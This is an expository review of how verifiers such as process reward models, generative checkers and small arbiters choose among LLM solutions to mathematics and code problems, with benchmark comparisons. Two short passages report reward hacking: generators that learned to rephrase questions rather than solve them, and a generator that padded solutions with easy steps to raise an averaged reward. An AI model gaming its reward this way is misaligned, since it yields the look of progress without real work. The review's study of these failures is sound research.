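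A very strong prover is no better, since it can solve the problem even after a useless step. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded generators with a strong prover's chance of success, the generators learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. The prover has to be good enough to succeed sometimes and weak enough for the step to affect its chance of success. According to their formal analysis, the steps that help the prover must also be broadly the same ones that help the generator.

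One way to build such a prover is to give the generator several attempts. If it succeeds with probability Q from some point, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose a step raises Q from 0.10 to 0.20:

| Prover | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, one attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
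| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma generator followed the same pattern, with best-of-4 provers beating best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers. A prover can be weaker than the generator. For a 27-billion-parameter generator, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the 27-billion-parameter model as its own prover.

On MATH problems, beam search with PAVs was over 8 per cent more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. Some of that gain came from searching during generation instead of choosing at the end, but including progress in the score also helped. Setlur and colleagues estimated that this made beam search about eight times as compute-efficient as scoring by the chance of success alone.

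Progress is less useful for choosing among finished solutions. When the progress of every step in a solution is summed, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final chance of success minus the starting one. The starting chance is the same for every candidate, so the sum ranks them exactly as the final chance would. Setlur and colleagues themselves used the predicted chance of success to make the final choice.

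### Combining the step scores

The rule that reduces a candidate's step scores to one number can decide which candidate wins. Take two four-step candidates, X with scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and Y with scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7:

| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.7 | Y |
| Product | 0.437 | 0.358 | X |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.7 | X |

Multiplying the scores makes most sense when each one is the probability that a step is correct. Because training stops at the first error, each score estimates the chance that its step is right given that all the earlier ones are. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability that the whole solution is right, even if the steps depend on one another. On this reading, X has a 44 per cent chance of containing no errors and Y has a 36 per cent chance.

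In practice the scores are not that accurate. If a PRM gives every sound step 0.95, a ten-step solution gets a product of 0.60 and an equally sound twenty-step one gets 0.36. The minimum avoids this penalty for length, but it depends on where the software splits the text. Splitting a step that scores 0.81 into two that score 0.9 each does not change the product but can raise the minimum. The geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for a solution of T steps, is a compromise. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tested PRMs on reasoning about images and found it the best or nearly the best of five rules.

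The difference between product and minimum is often small. When Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 candidates per problem, they solved 78.2 per cent of problems using the product and 77.6 per cent using the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as wrong instead of right, the minimum was slightly ahead.

Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores makes little sense if each score estimates the chance that the solution will end up correct. A solution whose scores rose from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.95 has a lower minimum and a lower product than one that stayed at 0.6 for all three steps, although the first is now much more likely to be right. The last score already takes the earlier steps into account. If each score instead measures whether that step is correct, the last one can be misleading, because the last step may follow correctly from an earlier mistake.

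The experiments mostly support this reasoning. The Qwen team found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or from an LLM judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reported a similar split between human and rollout labels. The last score also worked best in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), which trained its PRM on soft rollout labels. Using only the last score makes a PRM work like an ORM, yet this PRM still chose better answers than an actual ORM. Training on steps may therefore improve a verifier even when the earlier step scores are ignored.

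Other results are harder to reconcile. For a verifier trained on rollouts, *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that rules favouring high scores, including the maximum, beat the minimum and the product. But in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the maximum did poorly and the plain average did slightly better than the other rules. Gadetsky and colleagues found hardly any difference between the last score and the product for their unsupervised PRM. Both averaged 42.1 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator.

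There is still no standard rule for combining step scores, which complicates comparisons between PRMs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained to classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that output other kinds of score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score for every PRM it compares, including the Qwen team's, although that team used the product. The rule also matters when the combined score becomes a training reward, because a generator can raise an average by adding easy steps, as happened in experiments for *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026).

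When a candidate's score is the minimum of its step scores, it can reflect only the answer, even though the rule considers every step. In four public PRMs that the Qwen team examined, the lowest score fell on the final step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40 per cent of candidates.

### Writing out a check first

A standard PRM judges each step in the same single pass that reads it. A *generative PRM* writes out a check of the step before giving its verdict, so it can redo a calculation or reconsider a doubtful claim. The score is usually the probability the model then gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

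Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built a process reward model called ThinkPRM from models already trained to reason at length. Without further training, these models were unreliable judges. Changing a few words of the instructions could move their F1 on ProcessBench by 3 or 4 points. Some tried to solve the problem from scratch, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

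To fix this, Khalifa and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to check solutions from PRM800K. They kept a written check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label and it was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which covered about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1 per cent of PRM800K. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on these checks took an hour and a half on one A100 processor.

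The 1 per cent figure slightly understates how many human labels the method used, because rejecting the other checks took labels too. But these labels filtered examples of a skill the model largely had, whereas a standard PRM must learn the skill from its labels. The filter needed step labels to work well. When Khalifa and colleagues instead kept checks whose final verdict matched the answer key, ignoring the other steps, they got nearly twice as many examples but a clearly worse verifier.

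ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench than a standard PRM built on the same model and trained on all 712,000 labels in the PRM800K training set. It also did better outside mathematics, by 8 per cent on physics questions and 4.5 per cent on programming problems, although the physics test had only 86 questions. It was better than the standard PRM or about equal at selecting answers to MATH problems.

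ThinkPRM scores the solution as a whole, so it doesn't need a rule for combining step scores. After it has checked all the steps, the software adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. These probabilities tend to bunch near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to rank several candidates that all look right. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had marked one step wrong, it became more likely to mark later steps wrong.

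Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, also let the verifier run code. GenPRM writes an analysis of each step and a short Python program to test it. The software runs the program and returns the output before GenPRM gives its verdict. QwQ-32B, a later version of the model used for ThinkPRM, wrote the training examples.

Zhao and colleagues used rollouts to label steps by a form of progress, counting a step as correct if the completer's success rate after it was at least 80 per cent of the rate before it. This gave an F1 of 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 for ordinary hard labels. Requiring that the success rate not fall at all gave 72.3, presumably because many correct steps leave the chance of success unchanged and random variation in the rollouts then makes it appear to drop. They also discarded any solution on which an LLM judge disagreed with the labels, which left 23,000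 examples. Producing this small training set took a lot of compute, since they sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and ran 32 to 128 rollouts per step.

GenPRM can check a step several times and average the scores, which raised its F1 at every size:

| Model | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same labels to answer "yes" or "no" without a written check scored 60.0, so most of the improvement comes from the written check. With eight checks, GenPRM-7B scored 79.3 using its written analysis alone and 80.5 when it also ran its programs, so running code added little. It outscored the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM but not QwQ-32B, which scored 83.7 as a judge. Fan and colleagues' TIPS verifier, which also reasons in writing, has since scored higher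 than both.

A generative PRM takes more computation every time it runs, because it must generate its check one token at a time, while a standard PRM processes all of a candidate's tokens in parallel. ThinkPRM's training checks averaged 1,037 tokens. At that length, checking 64 candidates takes about 66,000 tokens, and averaging four checks per candidate takes four times as many. The same computation could be used to generate more candidates instead. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over more candidates was the better use of a small token budget, and that GenPRM's checks were worthwhile only with a larger one.

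### Reading the generator's internal state

The hidden-state reward model (HSRM) in *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reduces the compute needed for verification by using the generator's hidden states instead of the candidate's text. A *hidden state* is the long list of numbers that a generator computes at each token and uses to predict the next one. Earlier research had found that hidden states carry some information about whether the model's answer is right. HSRM saves the hidden state at the end of each step and passes the sequence to a very small network.

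For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator, each hidden state has 2,048 numbers. HSRM compresses it to 256 numbers, compares the steps with one another in a two-layer Transformer (the type of network that language models use), averages the results and outputs one score for the candidate. It therefore learns how to combine the steps instead of using a fixed rule. The whole network has about 2.1 million parameters for this generator and 3.4 million for the largest one tested. Because HSRM doesn't score steps separately, it is strictly speaking an ORM that takes steps as input.

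Li and Zhu trained it to rank candidates for the same problem. If s_i is the score of a correct candidate and s_j that of a wrong one, the loss for the pair is

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

averaged over all such pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the correct candidate leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Final-answer labels are enough, but a problem whose candidates are all right or all wrong teaches the network nothing.

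In 15 of 16 combinations of generator and test set, HSRM matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-reading verifier at choosing among eight candidates. On GSM8K, it came close to the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the verification compute. The Qwen PRM was better on harder problems, especially the AIME. Li and Zhu used only the Qwen PRM's last-step score, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

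Much simpler methods did almost as well. Li and Zhu tried rules such as taking the shortest candidate or the one the generator had assigned the highest probability. On average across the 16 combinations, HSRM beat the best of these rules by only 0.6 points. The comparison favours the simple rules, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each combination after seeing the results. But it suggests that much of HSRM's benefit is available without training anything.

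The hidden states contain information that a network this small cannot learn from text. On GSM8K with the smallest generator, HSRM reached 86.3 per cent accuracy, while a text-reading network of similar size reached 82.2. Using only the final hidden state gave 86.1, so the earlier steps added almost nothing. When the generator reasons at length before answering, including the earlier states can make the ranking worse, perhaps because they reflect ideas the generator later abandons. With a 4-billion-parameter generator reasoning this way, HSRM ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one 67 per cent of the time when it read the whole text, and 88 per cent when it read only the final answer section.

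HSRM's main restriction is that it needs the generator's hidden states. A developer can save these when running an open model, but commercial services that return only text do not provide them. Li and Zhu also trained a separate HSRM for each generator, because hidden states differ in size and meaning between models. The training compares only candidates from the same generator, so the scores of two HSRMs are not necessarily comparable when the conflicting answers come from different models.

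## How is a small arbiter trained to choose between whole answers?

An arbiter compares candidate answers directly, so their scores don't have to be on the same scale. The first small arbiters learned by imitating large models, but most recent ones are trained with reinforcement learning on questions with known answers.

### Imitating a larger judge

*JudgeLM* (2023) describes the older method. GPT-4 judged a large collection of model answers to open-ended questions, and its verdicts became training data for judges of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 more than 90 per cent of the time, and the smallest version could judge 5,000 samples in three minutes on eight A100 processors. *Prometheus* (2023) used a similar method for fine-grained grading.

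High agreement with the teacher does not guarantee high accuracy. If the teacher, GPT-4, is right on 80 per cent of pairs and the small judge agrees with it on 90 per cent, the judge's own accuracy could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. In mathematics, an answer key can catch many of the teacher's mistakes, but for open-ended questions there may be no better source of labels than the teacher.

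In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used an answer key to select training data for an arbiter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 24 candidate answers to each problem, and Gemini 1.5 Flash compared them in pairs, reasoning in writing and marking each candidate correct or incorrect. Of the 2.2 million comparisons, 1.3 million matched the answer key on both candidates. Liu and colleagues kept the 432,000 of these that strictly followed the instructions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them.

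### Comparing candidates in pairs

PairJudge RM picks a winner by knockout. The software pairs candidates that have different final answers, and the judge approves or rejects each one. If it approves only one, that candidate advances. If it approves both, the software picks one at random, and if it rejects both, both drop out. The tournament can stop once all the remaining candidates share an answer.

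Liu and colleagues tested the arbiter with three generators and 16, 32 or 64 candidates. On 500 MATH problems, it averaged 73.0 per cent, compared with 69.4 for a majority vote and 66.3 for the best of eight reward models. On OlympiadBench, its lead over the majority vote shrank to 1.1 points, and the vote did better in two of the nine combinations of generator and candidate count. The paper also reports a relative improvement of 40 to 60 per cent on the harder MATH problems, but over two reward models that were both weaker than the majority vote.

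They also tested whether a judge does better when it reads two candidates together. With the same training budget, a judge that read one solution at a time correctly assessed 67.7 per cent of MATH solutions and 56.9 per cent of olympiad ones, while the pairwise judge reached 70.4 and 64.2 per cent. But the two solutions in a test pair always had different answers, so at most one could be correct, and the single-solution judge lacked this information. An arbiter has the same advantage in real use, but this can raise its accuracy without making it any better at checking the mathematics.

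In a knockout, the judge writes a judgement for each comparison, and one mistake can eliminate the right answer. If only one of eight candidates is correct and the judge gets each of its matches right 90 per cent of the time, that candidate survives all three rounds with probability 0.9³, or 73 per cent. With 64 candidates there are six rounds, and the chance falls to 53 per cent. A mistake is less likely to matter when several candidates are correct, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) found that the early loss of a strong candidate was rarely a problem in practice. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), accuracy on MATH rose with each round of a knockout among eight.

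### Reading all the candidates at once

AggLM puts all eight candidate solutions in one prompt. Zhao and colleagues built it from Qwen3-1.7B, using about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They had Qwen3-1.7B write 128 solutions to each problem and divided these into 16 sets of eight. The prompt includes only the final write-up of each solution. Eight complete solutions would not fit, since each averages more than 10,000 tokens with the reasoning before the write-up, and the whole prompt can hold only 16,384.

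AggLM writes a solution for each set of candidate answers and earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. GRPO compares eight attempts at each set, so the model learns nothing when all eight succeed or all eight fail. If the arbiter has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on a difficult set, all eight attempts fail 66 per cent of the time. If it has a 99 per cent chance on an easy set, all eight succeed 92 per cent of the time.

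The mix of training sets therefore matters. Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones. Averaged over four competitions, the results were:

| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.5 |
| 0 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 45.7 |
| 10 | 46.4 |
| 20 | 45.9 |
| 50 | 46.5 |
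| 270 (all of them) | 43.0 |

Training on hard sets alone barely helped. Zhao and colleagues point to scarce rewards, and another likely reason is that the arbiter never saw a case where the common answer was right. Adding five easy sets for every hundred hard ones produced most of the gain, and the final version added 50.

The four competitions were two years of the AIME and two of the HMMT, a harder contest run by Harvard and MIT students. With candidates from Qwen3-1.7B, the generator used in training, AggLM beat every other method:

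| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate (pass@1) | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Best-of-8, AceMath 7B | 59.4 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 22.5 |
| Best-of-8, AceMath 72B | 56.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted only | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM-1.7B | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Perfect selection (pass@8) | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

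AggLM beat the vote by 2.8 to 5.4 points, closing 27 to 57 per cent of the gap between the vote and pass@8. Its lead was largest on problems where even the most common answer had few votes. The AceMath reward models mostly did worse than the vote, and the 72-billion-parameter one was little better than the 7-billion one. But Zhao and colleagues used these models as they were, while AggLM had trained on thousands of sets of candidates from the same generator. The table therefore can't show how much of AggLM's advantage comes from comparing candidates and how much from having trained on that generator's output.

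Practice at mathematics explains little of AggLM's improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained the generator to solve the same problems, its pass@1 rose by less than 5 points on three competitions and fell slightly on the fourth. AggLM also takes little compute to run, since it writes 3,000 to 3,800 tokens, about a third as many as one new solution. On three of the four competitions, AggLM scored higher with eight candidates than a vote did with sixteen.

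Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Zhao and colleagues averaged over 16 sets of candidates per problem and four AggLM outputs per set. This removes much of the random variation from sampling, but the scores still depend on which 30 problems the organisers set.

### Choosing by number

Toshniwal and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a selector that also starts from Qwen3-1.7B, but it ends by giving the number of the candidate it chooses. They trained it on 37,000 math problems that Qwen3-1.7B solves less than half the time. Each prompt contains 2 to 16 candidates, with at least one correct and no more than half correct. They trained a second selector on programming problems, using unit tests to label the candidates.

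These limits keep the task from being trivial, since always choosing the first candidate would fail at least half the time on average. The most common answer can still be correct, because the wrong candidates may give different answers from each other. The training data can therefore include both sets where the most common answer is right and sets where it is wrong, as AggLM needed. But the selector never trains on a set with no correct candidate, and its output format doesn't let it reject them all.

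Toshniwal and colleagues compared the small trained arbiter with larger Qwen3 models that they had only prompted to select an answer. Qwen3-1.7B again generated eight candidates per problem. The figures after ± show the spread over eight runs. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | n/a |
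| Prompted 4B selector | 61.3 ± 4.3 | 53.8 ± 4.2 | 34.2 ± 3.0 | 39.7 ± 0.8 |
| Prompted 8B selector | 65.8 ± 2.4 | 55.4 ± 3.1 | 38.8 ± 3.1 | 41.2 ± 0.7 |
| 1.7B selector trained on mathematics | 65.0 ± 4.0 | 54.2 ± 2.4 | 36.3 ± 4.2 | 36.5 ± 0.9 |
| 1.7B selector trained on code | 57.1 ± 3.8 | 44.6 ± 3.5 | 26.3 ± 5.2 | 36.8 ± 0.4 |
| Perfect selection (pass@8) | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

In mathematics, the trained 1.7B selector came close to a prompted model almost five times its size. Its differences from the 4B and 8B selectors are mostly within the spread between runs, so the order of the three is uncertain. The 1.7B selector beat the vote by 11 points on HMMT 2025, but by under 2 points, or less than one problem, on each of the two years of the AIME.

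Both trained selectors did clearly worse than the prompted 4B model on code. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that unit tests give noisier labels than an answer key, because faulty programs may pass them and correct ones may fail over formatting. They also argue that comparing programs means checking more things, such as unusual inputs and running time. Training on mathematics helped with code almost as much as training on code did, but training on code helped much less with mathematics.

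### Do arbiters write new answers or copy old ones?

*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an arbiter that writes its own solution finds an answer that none of the candidates had. The arbiter, called Sample Set Aggregator (SSA), reads five candidates from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator and writes the final answer. It has versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

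SSA chose well for its size. On average across five sets of mathematics problems, the majority vote scored 49.7 per cent, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM 53.0, the smallest SSA 54.7 and the largest SSA 56.1. Pass@5 was 59.7. A 7-billion-parameter model given the same job without being trained for it scored 43.8, which is worse than picking a candidate at random.

Nearly all of SSA's correct answers repeated one of the candidates. On olympiad problems, the 3-billion-parameter version was right 39.8 per cent of the time, and repeating a correct candidate accounted for 34.9 of those points. For the other 4.9 points, no candidate seemed to have the right answer, but when Qi and colleagues checked such cases by hand, they found that most of the candidates had contained it in a format their software could not read. SSA had a correct candidate and still answered wrongly on only 8.0 per cent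 of the problems, so it was limited mainly by the quality of the candidates.

SSA also stopped reasoning during training. Its outputs quickly shrank until they often just repeated the template from its instructions, and a version that Qi and colleagues trained to answer immediately did only slightly worse. They also tried the older method, fine-tuning SSA on comparisons that GPT-4.1 Nano wrote after being shown the correct answer. This worked slightly better than reinforcement learning for the 0.5-billion-parameter model but less well for the two larger ones.

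AggLM starts from a model already trained to reason, so it can do more reasoning of its own. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which all eight candidates were wrong and AggLM found the correct answer, 510. It came close to failing, since its written reasoning included uncertainty and the option of adopting 508 from one of the candidates. On HMMT 2024, with the generator's extended reasoning switched off, AggLM scored 17.0 per cent, while perfect selection from the eight candidates would have scored 16.1 (pass@8). The untrained arbiter also beat perfect selection, with 16.3, so both arbiters probably solved some problems themselves, using reasoning time that the generator had not had.

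Writing a new answer has a clearer advantage when an answer has many parts. *KARL* (2026) trains agents for knowledge work, where responses are often open-ended and voting doesn't directly apply. On one of its benchmarks, an arbiter that read five responses wrote a better one than all five 23.7 per cent of the time. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), using an arbiter stronger than the generator generally raised scores, and on one benchmark the result exceeded pass@8.

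There is little evidence that small arbiters do better by writing a new answer than by choosing an existing one when questions have short answers. AggLM and the NVIDIA selector share a starting model and three of their test competitions, but their scores aren't directly comparable. On AIME 2024, for instance, pass@8 was 76.5 per cent for AggLM's candidates and 70.0 per cent for the selector's.

### Reading the reasoning or counting the answers

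An arbiter that sees eight candidates can count their final answers and pick the most common one. Since that answer is usually a good guess, reinforcement learning will reward the arbiter for picking it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, tested for this with sets in which four to seven of the eight candidates were right. They swapped the correct and incorrect final answers and left the reasoning unchanged. If five candidates had correctly derived 12 and three had derived 15, the five would now end in 15 and the three in 12. An arbiter that follows the derivations should still answer 12.

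The arbiter trained by reinforcement learning lost up to 64 points, and an untrained one lost up to 52. Both often fell below 30 per cent, after scoring 80 to 90 per cent on several of the original sets. The test is artificial, because the last line of a real candidate seldom contradicts the working above it, but it is still strong evidence that these arbiters depended heavily on the stated answers.

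Wu and colleagues also built sets in which at most three of the eight candidates were right, and others in which none was. The candidates came from several different models. For arbiters built on Qwen3-1.7B, averages over ten benchmarks in mathematics and science were:

| Method | At most three correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.7 | 0 |
| Arbiter, prompted only | 25.8 | 13.0 |
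| Arbiter trained by reinforcement learning | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B solving the problem alone | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| TTT-Consolidate | 35.4 | 23.6 |

Training made the arbiter worse on both kinds of set, and it would have done better by ignoring the candidates and solving the problem itself. The choice of test sets may explain why this differs from AggLM's results. Zhao and colleagues tested on sets as the generator produced them, where the common answer is often right. An arbiter could do well there by learning when to trust the common answer, and still fail on sets where that answer is always wrong. Wu and colleagues also trained this arbiter themselves, as a baseline for their own method, so AggLM itself might do better.

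For each question, the TTT-Consolidate method briefly trains a small set of extra weights to predict the text of the candidate answers. The adjusted model then answers the question without the candidates in its prompt. Sampling and aggregation together take about one and a half times the compute of sampling alone. TTT-Consolidate lost between 5 and 17 points in the swapped-answer test.

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, makes counting impossible by scoring each candidate separately. An ordinary reasoning model goes from a question to reasoning and then to an answer. Korman trains an *inverse model* that is given the question P and the answer A and predicts the reasoning C. A candidate's score is roughly the average log-probability of its reasoning tokens:

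$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|C|}\log q(C \mid P, A)$$

where q is the inverse model and |C| the number of tokens. The idea is that sound reasoning is easier to predict from the answer it led to. Training on correct solutions alone did not work well, because the model tended to ignore the answer. Korman therefore added a penalty whenever the average score of a problem's correct candidates failed to exceed that of its wrong ones by at least 1. With average scores of −0.5 and −0.9, for example, the lead is 0.4 and the penalty 0.6.

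The generator and the inverse model were both versions of Qwen3-0.6B. Korman drew 32 candidates per problem and kept the problems that had both right and wrong candidates. The tests were GSM8K and Countdown, where the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target.

| Problems | Inverse model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct candidates in the minority | 92.9 | 38.8 |
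| Countdown, correct candidates in the majority | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GSM8K, correct candidates in the minority | 38.3 | 19.3 |
| GSM8K, correct candidates in the majority | 92.7 | 99.7 |

The vote gets some of the minority cases right because the wrong answers are split. Countdown favours the inverse model because the answer is a full arithmetic expression that reveals much of the solution. A simple program could also check that expression, so the task doesn't need a learned verifier. A useful arbiter has to recover correct minority answers without overturning too many correct majorities. On the ordinary word problems in GSM8K, where the answer is one number, the inverse model gained about 27 problems in the minority group and lost about 23 in the majority group. Overall it scored 76.5 per cent and the vote 75.4, a difference within the noise.

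### Choosing among a stronger model's answers

A small arbiter would be most valuable if it could choose between answers from a model stronger than itself. AggLM's training candidates all came from Qwen3-1.7B, but Zhao and colleagues also tested it on eight candidates from Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Pass@1 | Majority vote | AggLM-1.7B | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.2 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
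| AIME 2025 | 69.3 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| HMMT 2024 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 53.0 | 61.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 65.5 |

AggLM still works when a stronger model generates the candidates. But on AIME 2024 it gains 8.2 points over a single candidate, and voting alone gains 7.4. A stronger model's most common answer is right more often, so an arbiter that mainly counted answers would also seem to transfer well. The HMMT results are better evidence that AggLM does more than count, especially on HMMT 2024, where it beats voting by 8.4 points.

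The NVIDIA selector shows the same pattern. With candidates from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the version trained on mathematics beat the vote by 0.7 to 2.0 points on the AIME and by about 5 to 6 points on HMMT 2025. On code, there was little improvement to transfer. For Qwen3-8B's programs, the code selector scored 56.5 per cent, compared with 55.8 for a single sample and 67.0 for perfect selection.

A larger generator can be worse at a task than the smaller model its judge was built from. PairJudge RM, with 7 billion parameters, chose among 64 solutions to each MATH problem from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and scored 77.4 per cent, against 73.6 per cent for the vote. But the Llama model solved only 59.2 per cent of these problems in one attempt, while the Qwen2.5 model from which Liu and colleagues built the judge solved 73.6 per cent.

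These tests also give little evidence about how well an arbiter handles a different family of generator. AggLM and the NVIDIA selector were trained and tested only on Qwen3 candidates. Qi and colleagues did test SSA on candidates from Llama 3.1 8B. Its largest version averaged 42.0 per cent, ahead of the vote at 39.5 but behind the Qwen team's PRM at 43.4, which it had beaten on Qwen candidates.

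Transfer may weaken as the gap in ability between the generator and the arbiter grows. *S2J* (2025) found that models which solve more problems also judge pairs of answers more accurately. Even on problems that a model could solve, it misjudged between 14.9 and 35.2 per cent of the pairs. An arbiter may still notice a mistake in a solution it could not have written, but the tests with Qwen3-8B give little evidence of how often, because the arbiter could probably solve many of those problems itself.

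Some developers now train the arbiter and generator together. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AggLM by many of the same researchers, identifies a weakness in earlier arbiters, which were trained on different candidates from those they met in use. Its system, ParaGator, rewards the generator for sets containing at least one correct candidate, which encourages variety, and rewards the arbiter for a correct final answer. *SPIRAL* (2026) similarly trains one model to search, sample in parallel and combine the results. Joint training needs access to the generator's weights, so it is not an option for someone choosing between answers from a commercial model.

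## Does scoring steps pick better answers than scoring whole answers or voting?

A PRM needs step labels, which usually cost more than the answer-key labels for an ORM, and majority voting needs no training. The extra cost is worthwhile only if step scores pick better answers. In competition mathematics, PRMs have usually picked better answers than ORMs or majority voting, though sometimes by a small margin. In other subjects, PRMs have often done no better than ORMs, and PRMs trained on mathematics have done worse than majority voting.

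### The first two experiments

Uesato and colleagues compared these methods on the school word problems in GSM8K. They sampled 96 candidates per problem from a 70-billion-parameter generator, then chose the final answer by a majority vote or by a vote weighted with the scores of either an ORM or a PRM. To measure how often a correct answer came with faulty reasoning, they had people check 200 correctly answered problems for each method.

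| Method | Wrong final answers (%) | Correct answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Both reward models clearly beat the vote on final answers. The PRM's lead over the ORM is about nine of the 1,319 test problems. The difference in faulty reasoning is even less certain, at about two solutions in 200. If a step counts as wrong only when two people object to it, the rates of faulty reasoning are 0.6 per cent for the ORM and 0.5 per cent for the PRM. If one objection is enough, the rates are 8.3 and 6.5 per cent.

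The two reward models were also more alike than their names suggest. Uesato and colleagues had only 9,856 step labels, so they started the PRM's training from the finished ORM. The ORM had already learned something about judging steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with its own answer-key labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier to learn than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step can still lead to a good outcome.

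Lightman and colleagues used a stronger generator based on GPT-4, harder problems from MATH, and about 80 times as many step labels. They drew 1,860 candidate answers for each of 500 test problems. Choosing the answer the PRM scored highest solved 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent when the ORM did the scoring and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. The PRM's 29-problem lead over the ORM grew with the number of candidates. Weighting a vote by the scores did not noticeably improve the results.

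The two training sets weren't comparable, however. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly drawn solutions per problem, about ten times as much data as the PRM's training set, PRM800K, which is skewed towards wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model was trained on the same solutions, with either step labels from the large PRM, whole-solution labels from the same PRM, or whole-solution labels from the answer key. The models trained on step labels chose best among 500 candidates, however many solutions they had trained on. Whole-solution labels from the PRM came second, ahead of the answer key, probably because the PRM could reject right answers reached by faulty reasoning. This is the best evidence that labelling where a mistake occurs helps to train a verifier.

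They also tested the large models on recent exams, with 100 candidates per question. The AP exams cover university-level material taught in American schools.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
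| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The PRM led on all four exams, although it beat the vote in calculus by only three questions. The ORM lost to the vote on every AP exam and beat it overall only because of the AMC, where the most common answer was usually wrong.

### Later results in mathematics

The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues collects several later comparisons on MATH, and the PRM wins all of them, some by small margins. With 256 candidates per problem, the Math-Shepherd PRM beat an ORM by 4.1 points when Llama2-70B generated the answers, but by only 1.7 points with the stronger DeepSeek-67B. The largest leads, 8 and 10 points, come from Setlur and colleagues and are partly due to beam search.

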